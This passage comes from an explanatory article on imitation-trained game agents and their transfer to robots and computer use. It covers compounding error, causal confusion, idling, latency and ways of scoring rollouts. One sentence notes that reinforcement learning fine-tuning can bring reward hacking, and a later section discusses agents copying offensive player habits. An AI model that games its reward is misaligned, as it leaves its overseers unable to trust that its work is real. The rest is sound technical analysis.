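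Besides having less accurate labels than the recorded gameplay, the YouTube video had lower resolution and a different mixture of games, and it gave the model an additional pass of training. A cleaner test would replace the players' real inputs in the 259 recorded hours with the labeller's guesses and change nothing else. If the LIBERO score still fell, the wrong labels would be the cause. Choi and colleagues list the opposite effects among their open questions.

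### A second LIBERO test

A year later, Zhou, Shan and colleagues (2026) used the same recordings in *Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining*, taking 223 hours of human play from 20 games, all with the players' real inputs. They started from InternVLA-A1.5, a model already built to control robots, so they were testing whether gameplay adds anything to robot training.

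They gave the model two jobs during gameplay training. From the last second of frames and inputs, $H_t$, it had to predict the player's inputs over the next second, $Y_t$. It also had to produce a summary, $c_\theta(H_t)$, that would help a separate video model predict what the screen would show during that second. Leaving out some averaging, the loss is

$$\min_\theta\; -\log p_\theta(Y_t \mid H_t) \;+\; \bigl\lVert v\bigl(\tilde z_t,\, c_\theta(H_t)\bigr) - v^{*} \bigr\rVert^2$$

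The first term is behavioural cloning. In the second, $v$ is the video model, which receives the summary and a noisy version of the coming frames, $\tilde z_t$, and predicts the direction $v^*$ that separates the noise from the real frames. This is flow matching, the method NitroGen uses to generate gamepad actions. The video model's weights stay fixed, so training can reduce the prediction error only by putting better information into the summary. The team also blocked the summary from seeing the player's coming inputs, because a robot choosing its next movement doesn't have that information.

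After the gameplay stage, the team trained a separate copy of the model on each LIBERO suite, and did the same with the original model, using the same demonstrations and settings. The original model succeeded in 1,718 of 2,000 attempts (85.90 percent), and the model trained on gameplay succeeded in 1,811 (90.55 percent).

The gain was uneven. Success rose on 24 of the 40 tasks, fell on 10 and stayed the same on 6. In 50 attempts at each task, successes rose from 14 to 30 for putting two mugs on their plates, but fell from 42 to 24 for putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket. If tasks were independent and equally likely to rise or fall, a split as lopsided as 24 to 10 would occur about once in 40 times. But the ten tasks of a suite share one trained policy, so their results are not independent, and a single lucky training run can raise several of them together.

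#### Extra training, or extra training on games?

The model with gameplay training received 12,400 more updates than the original, each on 128 examples, for a total of about 1.6 million examples. That is about two and a half times the 640,000 examples used in the robot training that followed on each suite.

Extra training can improve a model for reasons that have little to do with games. Learning to predict the next second of any video might have taught it more about how things move. More training might also have moved its weights out of a poor configuration. To separate these effects from that of gameplay, the comparison model would need its own 12,400 updates on something else, such as ordinary video or more robot demonstrations. The team could also have kept the game video and shuffled the players' inputs to test whether the inputs mattered. Zhou and colleagues say their comparison doesn't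 isolate the effects of the game data, the two training objectives or the variation between runs.

The same objection applies to the earlier tests by Choi and colleagues, in which the model trained without gameplay also got no other training in its place. Comparing where the two studies found gains gives another reason for caution. The figures are percentage points gained from training on recorded play.

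| LIBERO suite | Choi and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | +1.4 | +9.2 |
| Object | +1.4 | +6.8 |
| Goal | +5.0 | +0.2 |
| Long | +39.4 | +2.4 |
| Average | +11.8 | +4.65 |

The two models' gains hardly overlap. If gameplay taught one particular skill, such as working through a series of steps, both models should have gained in the same places. The starting models were different, so this doesn't rule out a shared skill. But extra training of some kind may simply give the robot stage a better start, which would explain the pattern at least as well.

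### Photorealistic worlds and a robot dog

Navigation looked like the easiest skill to carry over from games. In one demonstration, Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, which had practised only in games and research simulations, walked to landmarks in photorealistic scenes generated by Genie 3.

*SIMA 2* calls this a proof of concept and mentions that an agent might eventually control a real robot through a keyboard and mouse. The Genie 3 scenes look like the real world but behave like a game. SIMA 2 acts in them through the same key presses and mouse movements it had always used, and a generated street has no wind, slipping feet or flat batteries.

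Gemini, the general model inside SIMA 2, was trained on a huge number of images, so it could presumably recognise a bench or a doorway before the gameplay training. SIMA 2's ability to steer probably came from the gameplay, because unmodified Gemini models failed at more than 90% of tasks in the training environments. Testing an unmodified Gemini in the same generated scenes would help show how much Gemini's earlier training and the gameplay each contributed.

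A demonstration without a success rate shows that an agent can do something, but gives little evidence of how often it succeeds. Five good clips could come from about 25 attempts by an agent that succeeds one time in five, or from five or six attempts by one that nearly always succeeds. The clips still have value, because before 2025 few people would have expected an agent trained on Goat Simulator to find its way around a realistic street at all.

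#### General Intuition's bet

General Intuition, which trains on clips from the Medal app, has attracted far more money for this idea than any academic team. It raised $320 million in June 2026 at a $2.3 billion valuation, bringing its total funding to $454 million, and its valuation had nearly tripled by September. According to The Robot Report's *General Intuition raises $320M to use video game data to train robots* (2026), the company argues that text only describes reality, while a gameplay clip captures a person perceiving a place and deciding how to move through it. The clips come with records of the players' actions, which other video lacks.

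The Robot Report says these records show exactly which button a player pressed and when, but Medal says it converts key presses into verbs such as "jump" and discards the originals. The verbs may be more useful for robots, since "turn left" describes an action a legged robot can take, unlike a press of the A key.

General Intuition's evidence on robots is a demonstration. Silicon Canals, a news site, reports that a model the company trained entirely on games, then fine-tuned on real-world data, controlled a four-legged robot in an office using just the front camera. The fine-tuning used only eight minutes of data, or about 9,600 frames at 20 frames a second.

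How impressive this is depends on what the model had to learn in those eight minutes. Four-legged robots usually come with software that keeps them balanced and turns simple movement commands into steps. If General Intuition's model sent commands of that kind, which seems likely, its task was nearly the same as a player's with a joystick, and the fine-tuning mostly had to teach it how fast and how sharply this robot moves. That would still be useful, because a robot maker could skip most of the work of collecting navigation data, but it would not show whether the method works for arms or hands.

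There is no comparison with a model of the same size that was fine-tuned on the same eight minutes of data but never trained on games. The Robot Report's article on the funding round includes no robot test results. The closest measurement of the same idea is the CANVAS test, where 259 hours of recorded play did not improve navigation, but a larger, noisier collection improved it by about eight points.

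### Would any video do?

Gameplay video might help train robots because it comes with the players' inputs, or because it shows things moving in space. If the second reason matters more, web video of kitchens and workshops is a better source. There is far more of it than there is gameplay video with recorded inputs, and it shows real hands moving real objects.

Runway, a company known for video generators, hopes to use ordinary video to train robots. Its robot model, Praxis-1, is a *world action model*, which predicts the coming video and the robot's actions together. *Introducing Praxis-1* (Runway, 2026) compares pretraining on general web video with pretraining on recordings of remotely controlled robots. Runway then fine-tuned each model on robot data and tested whether it could put an object in the right place.

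After 1,000 hours of pretraining video, models trained on web video missed by 16.1 centimetres on average and those trained on robot video by 16.0, a difference well within the margin of error over 93 evaluation pairs. Runway concludes that web video matches robot video, and that a robot policy's capability is now limited by how much general video it can learn from.

The first conclusion fits the figures, although both models may have been too weak for the kind of video to matter. The second is harder to support. According to the Korean forum post *Runway Praxis-1* (2026), the company's chart shows that increasing the video from 10 hours to 1,000 lowered the error from about 18 centimetres to about 16. A hundred times more video removed about a ninth of the error. If the trend continued, another hundredfold increase would bring the error to around 14 centimetres.

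The finished model did better in broader tests. Runway reports in *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) that the model succeeded in 46.2 percent of 1,200 attempts on RoboLab-120, an NVIDIA benchmark. The three competing models Runway lists scored between 28.0 and 42.9 percent.

After fine-tuning on a Google robot that wasn't in its earlier training data, Praxis-1 also succeeded in 80.0 percent of attempts on SimplerEnv, a simulated test. The policy that Google originally built for that robot succeeded in 52.4 percent. Praxis-1 has 27 billion weights, far more than the models in either of the LIBERO studies, so we can't infer from these scores what video pretraining would do for a small model.

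Other robot teams have also found plain video useful. 1X's *From Video to Action* describes a policy for the company's humanoid robot, NEO, that first generates a video of the robot following a written instruction and then works out the movements that would produce it. 1X reports that the policy handles new objects and tasks without pretraining on large amounts of robot data. The company credits part of this to the robot's human shape, since a video of a person opening a drawer is close to a video of NEO doing it. In a game, by contrast, the character opens a drawer when the player presses a key, often without visibly touching it.

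In *OpenWAM*, a framework from Stanford, pretraining on more than 10,000 hours of robot video raised the model's success on LIBERO's Long suite from 68.4 to 97.8 percent, a gain of 29 points. Choi's team, which had the most striking gameplay result, started from a lower score and gained 39 points on the same suite with 259 hours of recorded play. The models and training recipes differ, so these figures don't show that an hour of gameplay is worth more than an hour of robot video. They do suggest that several kinds of pretraining can greatly improve scores on the Long suite, so a large gain there is weak evidence for anything special about games.

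To find out what games contribute, a team could pretrain four copies of a network for equally long, one on gameplay with the players' inputs, one on the same gameplay without them, one on web video and one on robot video. If the first copy did best on navigation and the others did as well or better on handling objects, games would have a clear use. Runway's comparison covers only web and robot video, and the two gameplay studies cover only gameplay with inputs.

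#### General models overtake here too

The choice between kinds of video may matter less than it did a year ago. The evaluation company Playground combines several robot benchmarks into one index. Its report *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) says that general language models ranked first and second on this index in November 2026, ahead of every model designed for robot control. The report attributes the recent acceleration to GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

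Playground has followed five benchmarks since January 2025. The share of their tasks that the best policy completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent over one year, then to 43 percent in the next three months. Precise tasks, which had shown no measurable progress during that year, improved sharply in those three months.

These models have the same drawbacks as general models do in games. Playground finds that the robots they control are still slow and that the most capable systems cost the most to run. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. A robot that sorts parcels all day has to work quickly and cheaply, so there is still a role for smaller models that start with useful prior training. Gameplay is one of several competing possible sources of that training.

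### The mouse and keyboard outside games

When OpenAI published Video PreTraining in 2022, it already argued that the method could extend to general computer use because it worked through an ordinary mouse and keyboard. For computer use, the network's outputs can stay the same, since a spreadsheet accepts the same clicks and key presses as Minecraft. The training method would also be the same, with recordings of people working on computers in place of Minecraft videos.

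Some actions are easier to label on a desktop than in a 3D game. Differences in mouse sensitivity do less harm because the cursor is visible. A labeller can follow it across the screen, and a policy can learn to move it to a position rather than by a distance. A labeller can also follow typed letters as they appear one after another.

Other inputs barely change the screen. Saving a file with a keyboard shortcut may change only a small mark beside the file's name. If the labeller misses most of these presses, a policy trained on its labels learns to edit documents but hardly ever save them. A password appears as a row of dots, so the labeller can count the keystrokes but can't identify them. When nothing moves for a long time, the person may be reading, thinking or away from the computer, and the recording looks the same in each case.

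In early 2026, the start-up Standard Intelligence announced FDM-1, a model built in this way. The company collected 11 million hours of screen recordings, about 40 times as much video as OpenAI found for Minecraft. It trained an inverse dynamics model to label the video, then trained FDM-1 on part of the labelled video. Most computer-use systems work from separate screenshots, but FDM-1 learns from continuous video and compresses it so heavily that it can take in nearly two hours at once. This is useful for office work, where what someone types may depend on a figure they read an hour ago.

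Standard Intelligence showed FDM-1 shaping a gear in a 3D modelling program and exploring an application to find bugs. After fine-tuning on less than an hour of driving data, FDM-1 also steered a real car through San Francisco streets by pressing arrow keys. As with General Intuition's robot dog, engineers had already reduced the car to a few simple controls, so a model that had learned to react to video needed little more data. The evidence in both cases is a demonstration. It shows that pretraining on screen video can produce a model that learns a new control task quickly, but it doesn't show how often that model would finish an ordinary day's tasks in an office.

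FDM-1 learned from people using computers, so its results are better evidence for the method than for the value of games. There is less evidence on whether gameplay itself helps with other software. Choi and colleagues built a recorder that can capture web browsing and office programs as well as games, but they recorded only games, partly because a game screen rarely contains anything private. They acknowledge that games may not cover the full range of desktop work. Few games require players to fill in a form or type a paragraph, though players get plenty of practice at aiming a cursor and reading menus. SIMA 2 used that practice when it found the right buttons in menus it had never seen.

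ByteDance's agent Game-TARS was trained on both gameplay and recordings of computer work. This shows that one network can learn from both, but not that learning one helped with the other. Testing that would require comparing it with two more versions, each trained on only one kind of data.

General-purpose models can operate most desktop programs by taking a screenshot, reasoning about it and choosing a click. This is too slow for fast games, but a ten-second pause does no harm when the window will look the same afterwards. Learning from video is more useful for work that needs continuous hand movement, such as drawing, editing video or rotating a part in a modelling program to check it from behind.

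## Why do agents trained by imitation fail?

Behavioural cloning trains a policy on frames from human play, but when the policy plays, its own actions determine which frame comes next. A policy can therefore predict recorded actions well and still play badly, and most of the failures that researchers report stem from this difference. Further training with reinforcement learning can fix some of these failures, but it introduces other problems, such as forgetting and reward hacking.

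### Small mistakes that add up

Suppose an agent turns slightly too far in a corridor and ends up facing the wall from a few centimetres away. Good players rarely end up in that position, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. The agent's next action is close to a guess, and a bad guess takes it somewhere even less familiar. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad it can get. Let the policy slip with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while it is in situations like those in its training data, and let an episode last $T$ steps. Every step spent off course costs one point. In the worst case, an agent that slips at step $t$ never gets back, so it loses all the remaining steps. The expected cost is then at most

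$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1) \;=\; \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \;\le\; \varepsilon T^2$$

If a slip had no effect on later frames, the expected number of lost steps would be only $\varepsilon T$. Because it grows with $T^2$ instead, doubling the length of a task roughly quadruples the number of lost steps. An agent that slips once per 1,000 actions and never recovers loses about 5 steps of a 100-step task on average, and about 19 steps of a 200-step task.

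The proficient Minecraft players whom Baker and colleagues measured needed a median of 1,390 actions to make wooden tools. At one slip per 1,000 actions, the chance of getting that far without a slip is

$$0.999^{1390} \approx 0.25$$

Suppose an agent has a 0.1 percent chance of error at each action, independent of its other actions. Its chance of making no errors would be 6 percent over the 2,790 actions it takes to make stone tools, and about one in 27 billion over the 24,000 actions it takes to make a diamond pickaxe.

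Those figures are far too pessimistic because they are calculated as if every mistake were fatal. An agent that misses a tree trunk by a few pixels loses only a second if it can aim again. The table gives the average share of steps that three hypothetical agents spend off course.

| Agent | Task of 1,390 actions | Task of 24,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| One slip per 1,000 actions, never recovers | 46% | 96% |
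| One slip per 10,000 actions, never recovers | 7% | 62% |
| One slip per 1,000 actions, recovers within 20 actions | 2% | 2% |

Teaching an agent to recover from a mistake within a second helps more than making it ten times more accurate, and the difference grows as the task gets longer.

#### Teaching recovery

In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published DAgger, a method that supplies the missing examples. The policy plays, an expert marks the action they would have taken in each situation it reached, and the policy trains again with these examples added. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell showed that the total error then grows only in proportion to $T$, as long as an expert could recover from any single wrong action with limited additional error.

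DAgger needs an expert to be available during training. *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (2020) describes an entry in a Minecraft competition whose rules forbade extra data, so the team used plain behavioural cloning. The entry came fifth of the ten finalists, from a field of 40. The browser-game agent in *APPRENTICE* used a program as its expert, which is possible only where somebody can write such a program.

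Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, used a less labor-intensive version. A person watched the policy play, took over when it got stuck or started repeating itself, steered it back to a normal situation, and then returned control. Training used only the person's actions as targets, so the policy did not learn to imitate its own mistakes. These corrections made up less than 1 percent of the recordings. The team published no comparison with a model trained without them, so their effect is unknown.

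#### A Quake agent that never finishes the level

For *Cortex*, Dzmitry Malyshau trained a small policy on 475 hours of people playing the 1996 shooter Quake, then gave it 40 two-minute attempts at the first level. In every attempt it got through the opening doors, past the room with a wall button, and down to the floor below. It killed at least one enemy in 38 attempts, but it died in 33 and never finished the level.

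The videos show the agent repeatedly stuck against walls and in water. The human recordings contain similar-looking moments, but players turned different ways to get out, so the data contains no single response for the agent to copy. Malyshau calls the failures consistent with compounding error, and a stronger claim would not be justified because no experiment isolated the cause.

Malyshau also tried training more often on moments of human play that resembled the agent's failures, which required no new recordings. Deaths fell from 15 to 10 in 20 attempts, but the agent developed a habit of sprinting down corridors, and the number of attempts with a kill fell from 19 to 16. As a next step, Malyshau proposes having a person correct the agent, as in the 2026 work.

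#### Off course from the first frame

A policy can also face unfamiliar input before it has made any mistake. Yue and colleagues found that their models did well on recordings but much worse in live play, and traced part of the gap to differences between the training and live images. The training videos had lossy compression, unlike the live frames. The training code and the game-playing code also shrank frames with different functions. People couldn't see the difference between the shrunken frames, but it changed the policy's outputs.

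The team made the resizing identical and trained on frames with random changes in colour, blur and noise, which greatly narrowed the gap. The same problem is larger for a policy trained on web video, because uploaders use different settings.

### Copying the previous action

*Causal confusion* happens when a policy predicts an action from something that accompanies it rather than from its cause. The standard example comes from Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine, who named the problem in 2019. A driver brakes for obstacles, and a light on the dashboard comes on whenever the brake is down. A clone trained on frames that include the light can learn to brake when the light is on. It then predicts the recorded actions well but doesn't brake for the next obstacle.

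In games, a policy can predict most of a player's actions by repeating the previous one. If a player holds the forward key for 60 frames and then releases it for 60, this policy is wrong on only 2 of the 120 frames, when the key goes down and when it comes up. It is right 98 percent of the time without using the screen.

A policy can get a low training loss without using the screen. If a key changes state once every 60 frames on average, a policy that always gives a change a probability of 1/60 has an average loss of 0.085, compared with 0.69 for one that gives it a probability of 1/2. Learning to use the picture can then lower the loss by at most another 0.085.

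The same policy is useless in play. If it always takes the most likely action and starts with the key up, it never presses the key. If it samples from its probabilities, it presses the key about three seconds after releasing it, whether there is a meadow or a cliff ahead.

Copying the previous action is also more accurate at higher frame rates, because the same key press covers more frames. A copying policy that is wrong twice in 120 frames at 20 decisions a second would be wrong twice in 60 frames at 10. When Malyshau raised the Quake agent's rate from 10 to 20 decisions a second, the agent got less far through the level and made two kills instead of seven. Each version had only four attempts, so this is weak evidence at best.

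#### Hiding past actions, then restoring them

In *Pixels to Play*, Yue and colleagues at first gave their 2025 model its own past actions as input. It scored well on recordings but played poorly, and its play improved once they hid the past actions.

Hiding a policy's past actions from it removes information it may need. In the racing game Need for Speed, players can shift into gear at any point in the countdown before a race. A player who has not shifted yet becomes more likely to do so as the countdown runs out. A policy that can't see its past actions can't learn this pattern, because its input doesn't show whether it has already pressed the key.

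Hiding the log of past key presses doesn't completely stop an agent from learning to copy its previous actions, because the video can still reveal them. In Minecraft, an arm in mid-swing shows that the attack button is already down, and a series of frames shows which way the view has been turning.

The team expected to add past actions back to the model's input once it had bigger models and more data, and it did so in 2026. The new model was trained on more than 8,300 hours of recorded play from over 40 games, including Doom, Fortnite and Goat Simulator. It comes in four sizes, from 150 million to 1.2 billion weights, and each takes in the last 200 frames (ten seconds) and the actions taken during them. Yue and colleagues released the recordings, code and trained models, and Malyshau got the Quake data from this release.

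With its past actions restored, the policy held keys down for lengths of time more like a person's. It still showed strong causal confusion when it was trained on little data, or when the main network predicted each key directly, without the small separate network that turns one summary into a full set of keys and mouse movements.

A small model does not automatically get the same benefit. When Malyshau gave the Quake policy its previous action as an input, and blanked out that input half the time during training, the agent got about as far as before but made at least one kill in 17 of 20 attempts, down from 19.

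#### Does scale cure it?

Yue's team tested this first on a toy version of the braking problem. A small network received two yes-or-no facts, whether an obstacle was ahead and whether the brake light was on, plus three random numbers. It trained only on perfect driving. The team then measured

$$c = \log p(\text{brake}\mid \text{obstacle, light off}) - \log p(\text{brake}\mid \text{no obstacle, light on})$$

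A network that has learned the right cause scores high, and one that relies on the light scores below zero. Networks with more layers reached a good score sooner. A network with no non-linear layers made no progress, even though a simple linear rule solves the problem, so the training process caused the failure here, not a limit on what the network could represent.

Commercial games offer no such clean test, so the team measured how much the full-sized models depended on the picture. It took recorded play, replaced about half the frames with frames from other scenes in the same game, and left the past actions alone. The score is the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the swap:

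$$\text{score} = \sum \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o,a)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid \tilde o,a)\bigr)$$

Here $o$ is the original series of frames, $\tilde o$ is the altered series, and $a$ is the past actions. A policy that only copies its past actions scores zero. The score rose with the amount of data. It also rose with model size, except among models trained on just 30 million frames, or about 420 hours.

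This is decent evidence that larger models use the picture more, but weaker evidence that they use it well, because a policy that fired whenever the sky changed colour would also score above zero. The scores kept rising after the models began to overfit and their predictions on new recordings got worse, as would happen if the models were memorising frames.

Larger models also tended to play better, but the differences were small. In a simple hovercraft game that the team built, the largest model took 36.8 seconds a lap and the smallest 41.1. In a simple shooter, they scored 26.6 and 25.3, a difference well within the spread between runs. People who compared videos without being told which model was playing preferred the larger models.

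#### Making repeated actions count for less

*Game-TARS* attacks the problem through the loss. In ByteDance's recordings, more than 90 percent of actions were the same as the one before, so the easy repeats drowned out the moments when a player decided something. Wang and colleagues gave each step a weight $\omega_t$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\omega_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_1,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},o_t), \qquad \omega_t = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k_t-1}$$

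$k_t$ counts how long the action has gone on, so a new action has weight 1, its first repeat 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on. A key held for 60 frames has a total weight of about 2, half of it on the frame where the player pressed the key. The copying policy in the earlier example now fails on half of the total weight instead of a sixtieth.

| | Ordinary loss | Decaying loss |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions on recordings, all steps | 59% | 47% |
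| Correct predictions where the action changed | 12% | 39% |
| Success at Minecraft exploring and handling objects | 44.9% | 46.2% |
| Success at Minecraft combat | 14.5% | 22.2% |
| Success at Minecraft crafting menus | 37.8% | 42.3% |

The model trained with the ordinary loss predicted the recordings better but played worse. Its accuracy was 59 percent overall but only 12 percent at the moments that mattered, which is consistent with copying.

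The weights distort what the policy learns, though. Suppose players have a one in 60 chance of releasing a key at each frame. After the key has been down for ten frames, a repeat counts about a thousandth as much as a release, so the policy minimizes the loss by releasing the key with a probability of about 95 percent. A Minecraft player has to hold attack for 60 steps to break a log. The policy can still learn to do that if the picture makes the right choice nearly certain, and the success rates suggest that the weights help more than they hurt.

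### Freezing

In Baker and colleagues' recordings of Minecraft players, the most common action was the null action, which made up 35 percent of all steps. Players do nothing while they wait for something in the game to finish, hesitate between actions, or fetch a glass of water. Early versions of OpenAI's policy did nothing far more often, in many cases more than 95 percent of the time.

A perfect copy of the players would idle 35 percent of the time, so imitation alone doesn't explain why the agent idled 95 percent of the time. The ratio of idle to active time rose from about 1:2 to 19:1, so the agent idled roughly 35 times as long for the same amount of activity. Pauses are easy to prolong by mistake because the screen hardly changes during one, and the previous action, also nothing, predicts the next one very well. A player ends a pause for a reason that never appears on the screen, such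 as having finished a glass of water. The policy has only a small learned probability of moving again, and if it underestimates that probability 35-fold, its pauses last 35 times as long.

The way a policy chooses its keys can also produce idleness that no player showed. Suppose that at some moment every player presses exactly one of 20 keys, all equally popular. A network that decides on each key separately presses each one with probability 5 percent, so it presses none of them with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 percent. Baker and colleagues trained such a network on data with every idle step removed, and it was still idle far more often than the version that picks a whole combination of keys at once.

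Their main remedy was to cut idle steps from the training data. They tried cutting every idle step, only runs of at least 3, and only runs of at least 21, and all three raised the crafting rate. Cutting runs of at least 3 worked slightly best, but they found this out only after training their largest models with every idle step removed. For NitroGen, Magne and colleagues went further and dropped every stretch of play that was mostly idle.

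Both filters also remove useful waiting. A Minecraft player who puts iron ore in a furnace waits ten seconds for an ingot. After filtering, the recording jumps from the ore to the ingot, and the policy never trains on the wait. Wang and colleagues raise this objection to OpenAI's filter. Their decaying loss keeps the wait in the data but gives it less weight, so the 200 idle steps count about as much as two.

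### Plans that the screen does not show

A policy that isn't given a goal has to infer the player's plan from earlier gameplay, but many policies receive very little of that gameplay as input.

At a fork where half the players go left and half go right, a policy that chooses a new action at every step from the current frame alone keeps switching between the two. After 100 steps it has typically moved only about 10 steps from where it began. If it picks 16 actions at once, as NitroGen does, the same 100 actions typically take it about 40 steps. This probably partly explains why Magne and colleagues got steadier behaviour from 16 actions than from one. The switching ends once the agent has drifted far enough to one side that most players seeing that frame went the same way.

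Giving an agent more memory does not always help. Earlier frames did not help NitroGen, and Magne and colleagues suggest that in action games the current frame already holds enough information. That may be true of dodging a sword, but their test was unlikely to show a benefit from memory because they had chosen tasks in which the opening frame was enough to indicate what to do. A longer history also gives a policy more to copy from. When Malyshau increased the Quake agent's memory from four frames to eight, its predictions on recordings improved but its play did not.

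An agent sometimes can't tell what to do from a single frame. In one Quake maze, the player has to press three red buttons to open a door, and a corridor looks the same whether the player has pressed two or three. Yue's 2026 models, which had ten seconds of memory, often missed a button. The team attributes this to the training signal, since a player who walks past a button takes almost the same actions as one who presses it.

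Telling the policy to "press the red button" made it succeed much more often, at all four model sizes. The team got its training instructions cheaply by having a commercial vision-language model review the recordings and guess what someone might have told the player to do. So far, the policy follows only simple instructions like those it trained on.

Instructions don't give an agent a plan for the next twenty minutes. NitroGen can't make one, and Magne and colleagues describe it as reacting only to the short context it receives. Game-TARS can remember more than 2,000 steps because it keeps only recent frames in full and, for older steps, just the thoughts it wrote down, which take much less room than images. At 50 to 100 milliseconds a step, that covers about two to three minutes, while a good player needs more than 20 minutes to make a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft.

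### Acting in time

A policy that makes 20 decisions a second has 50 milliseconds for each one, including the time to capture the screen and send the keys. A late action takes effect after the situation has changed. If the view is turning at 180 degrees a second, a delay of 50 milliseconds puts the aim off by nine degrees.

Malyshau timed three policies on the same consumer graphics card, an RTX 5080, leaving out screen capture and the game itself.

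| Policy | Time per calculation | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex | 4 ms | One decision, lasting 100 ms |
| Yue's 2026 model, 150 million weights | 40 ms | One decision, lasting 50 ms |
| NitroGen | 51 ms | 18 actions, together lasting 300 ms |

Cortex trains quickly because it has only 11 million trainable weights, added to an existing image network whose 29 million weights stay fixed. Training the policy took 3.3 minutes once that network had processed all the frames, a step that would take an estimated 23 hours on a graphics card.

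In theory, NitroGen computes actions faster than it needs to, but it doesn't see new frames while it carries them out. If it finishes all 18 actions before it takes the next frame, it can need about 350 milliseconds to respond to an enemy who appears just after the previous frame.

The need for speed also limits how far larger models can reduce causal confusion. They make more use of the picture, but they are slower. On the more powerful RTX 5090, Yue's smallest model makes 80 decisions a second and the largest makes 40, so a model much less than half as fast as the largest could not play at 20 decisions a second.

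Slowness does not explain why the Quake agent fails, however. Malyshau's test stops the game clock while a policy computes, so Cortex never acted late, yet it finished none of its 40 attempts. Yue's smallest model and NitroGen each finished none of their five attempts and seldom got beyond the first rooms. Those ten attempts are weak evidence of which model is better, especially as NitroGen played through an improvised gamepad-to-keyboard mapping that had no jump button.

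### Habits copied from players

A cloned policy copies the players' habits along with their skills. The best-documented example is freezing, and another is the Counter-Strike agent's habit of shooting chickens. After OpenAI fine-tuned its policy on house-building recordings, the policy raided villages more often, which is normal for someone playing alone but a nuisance in a shared world.

The way gameplay is recorded can also give an agent bad habits. Some of the ByteDance players who spoke their thoughts aloud stopped playing while they talked, so the recordings paired a great deal of reasoning with doing nothing. This would teach a model to stand still while it thinks. To fix this, Wang and colleagues had the model write new reasoning at difficult moments and kept it only when it led to the action the player had taken.

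The explanations for other failures are guesses. Yue's team pretrained one model on about ten times as much web video, with inferred actions, and then fine-tuned it on the recordings. It predicted new recordings much better than the same model trained without the web video, but judges did not clearly prefer its play. The team suspects that the unrelated footage taught it odd movements that don't suit the game.

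Agents trained by imitation may also copy offensive behaviour. Baker and colleagues pointed out that players could spell out insults in Minecraft blocks, and that a policy trained on such videos might learn to do the same. They had seen no such behaviour in the contractor recordings they watched, and thought it too rare on the web for the policy to reproduce. That is a reasonable assumption for one agent in a laboratory, but a faithful clone repeats rare behaviour at the rate it occurs in its data. If one recorded hour in 10,000 contains something offensive, a million hours of play by copies of the agent would contain about 100 such hours.

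An agent's controls also affect what it can copy. OpenAI's policy could not type arbitrary letters, so it could not have learned to copy abusive chat messages, but Game-TARS and Yue's models use the whole keyboard.

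## How can anyone tell how good such an agent is?

An agent in a 3D game is much harder to rate than a chess program, whose results anyone can read off the board. Commercial games rarely let outside programs read the player's health, position or inventory, so a tester has to judge from the screen. Many tasks also have no clear end. If a user asks an agent to build a house in the style of the village, it might stop at four walls and a roof, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it had finished.

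Researchers could avoid both problems by measuring the policy's loss on recordings it hadn't trained on. The loss measures how well the policy predicts the players' actions. This test is quick and doesn't require a copy of the game, but the loss is a poor guide to how well the policy plays.

### Prediction and play

Baker and colleagues trained OpenAI's Minecraft policy for 30 passes through the web video. The policy collected and crafted no less in the game as training went on, and the versions fine-tuned from later stages played better. This happened even though its loss on the contractors' recordings began to rise after seven passes, which researchers usually take as a signal to stop training. Its loss on web video held back from training kept falling.

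The team suspected that the contractors played differently from people who post videos, or that the contractors' recordings looked different. A policy's loss can also rise while it gets better at copying the player. Suppose an early policy gives the player's action a probability of 0.9 on 95 frames out of 100 and 0.1 on the other five, for an average loss of 0.215. A later policy gives 0.98 on the 95 frames and 0.01 on the five, for an average loss of 0.249. If both policies sample their actions, the later one matches the player on about 93 frames and the earlier one on 86.

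The choice of recordings also matters. Before fine-tuning, the smallest of the three networks OpenAI compared had the highest loss on web video but the lowest on the contractors' recordings, and it played best. Ranking the networks by their loss on web video alone would have put them in reverse order of how well they played. After fine-tuning on the house-building recordings, the largest network had the lowest loss on contractor play and the best results in the game.

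### Scoring a rollout

To find out how well an agent plays, researchers have to let it play and then decide whether it succeeded. They do this in several ways, and each one misses something.

| Who or what decides | What it requires | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A check on the game's internal state | A game that exposes its state | Anything the check's author didn't think of, such as damage done on the way |
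| A check on the text on screen | A message that appears on success | Results that leave no message, and successes by accident |
| Human raters watching a video | Time and money | Whatever the video doesn't show |
| An AI judge watching a video | A rubric that agrees with people's judgements | Whatever the model consistently misjudges |

State checks are exact, but they can miss differences between attempts. Jiang and colleagues score each attempt at their web games by the highest progress it reached. If the task is to collect ten coins, an agent that collects eight and then falls into a pit gets the same score as one that still holds eight at the end. The checks can also contain errors. People reviewed all 287 tasks in the team's test set and found no errors, but repeating that review for every new set of games would take a lot of work.

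In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team could use state checks only in its research environments and in Minecraft. For eight commercial games, it wrote programs that read on-screen text, look for certain pixel colours or examine the agent's own inputs. Somebody has to write each check by hand, but it can then run automatically any number of times. Such a check can detect that the agent has picked up wood, because the game shows a message, but not that it is standing under a tree, because that changes nothing the program could look for.

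For the remaining tasks, the team paid people to watch videos of the agent. Raters don't always agree, so each video received five independent ratings. If each rater is right 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of five is right 94 percent of the time. But more raters don't help when they all make the same mistake, for example because the instruction is ambiguous or the camera was facing the wrong way.

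The Gemini model that scored SIMA 2's practice in ASKA used a rubric that the team had matched to people's preferences on a small set of videos. The rubric could stop matching people's preferences as the agent learns to do things that those videos didn't show.

### SIMA 2's stricter rules

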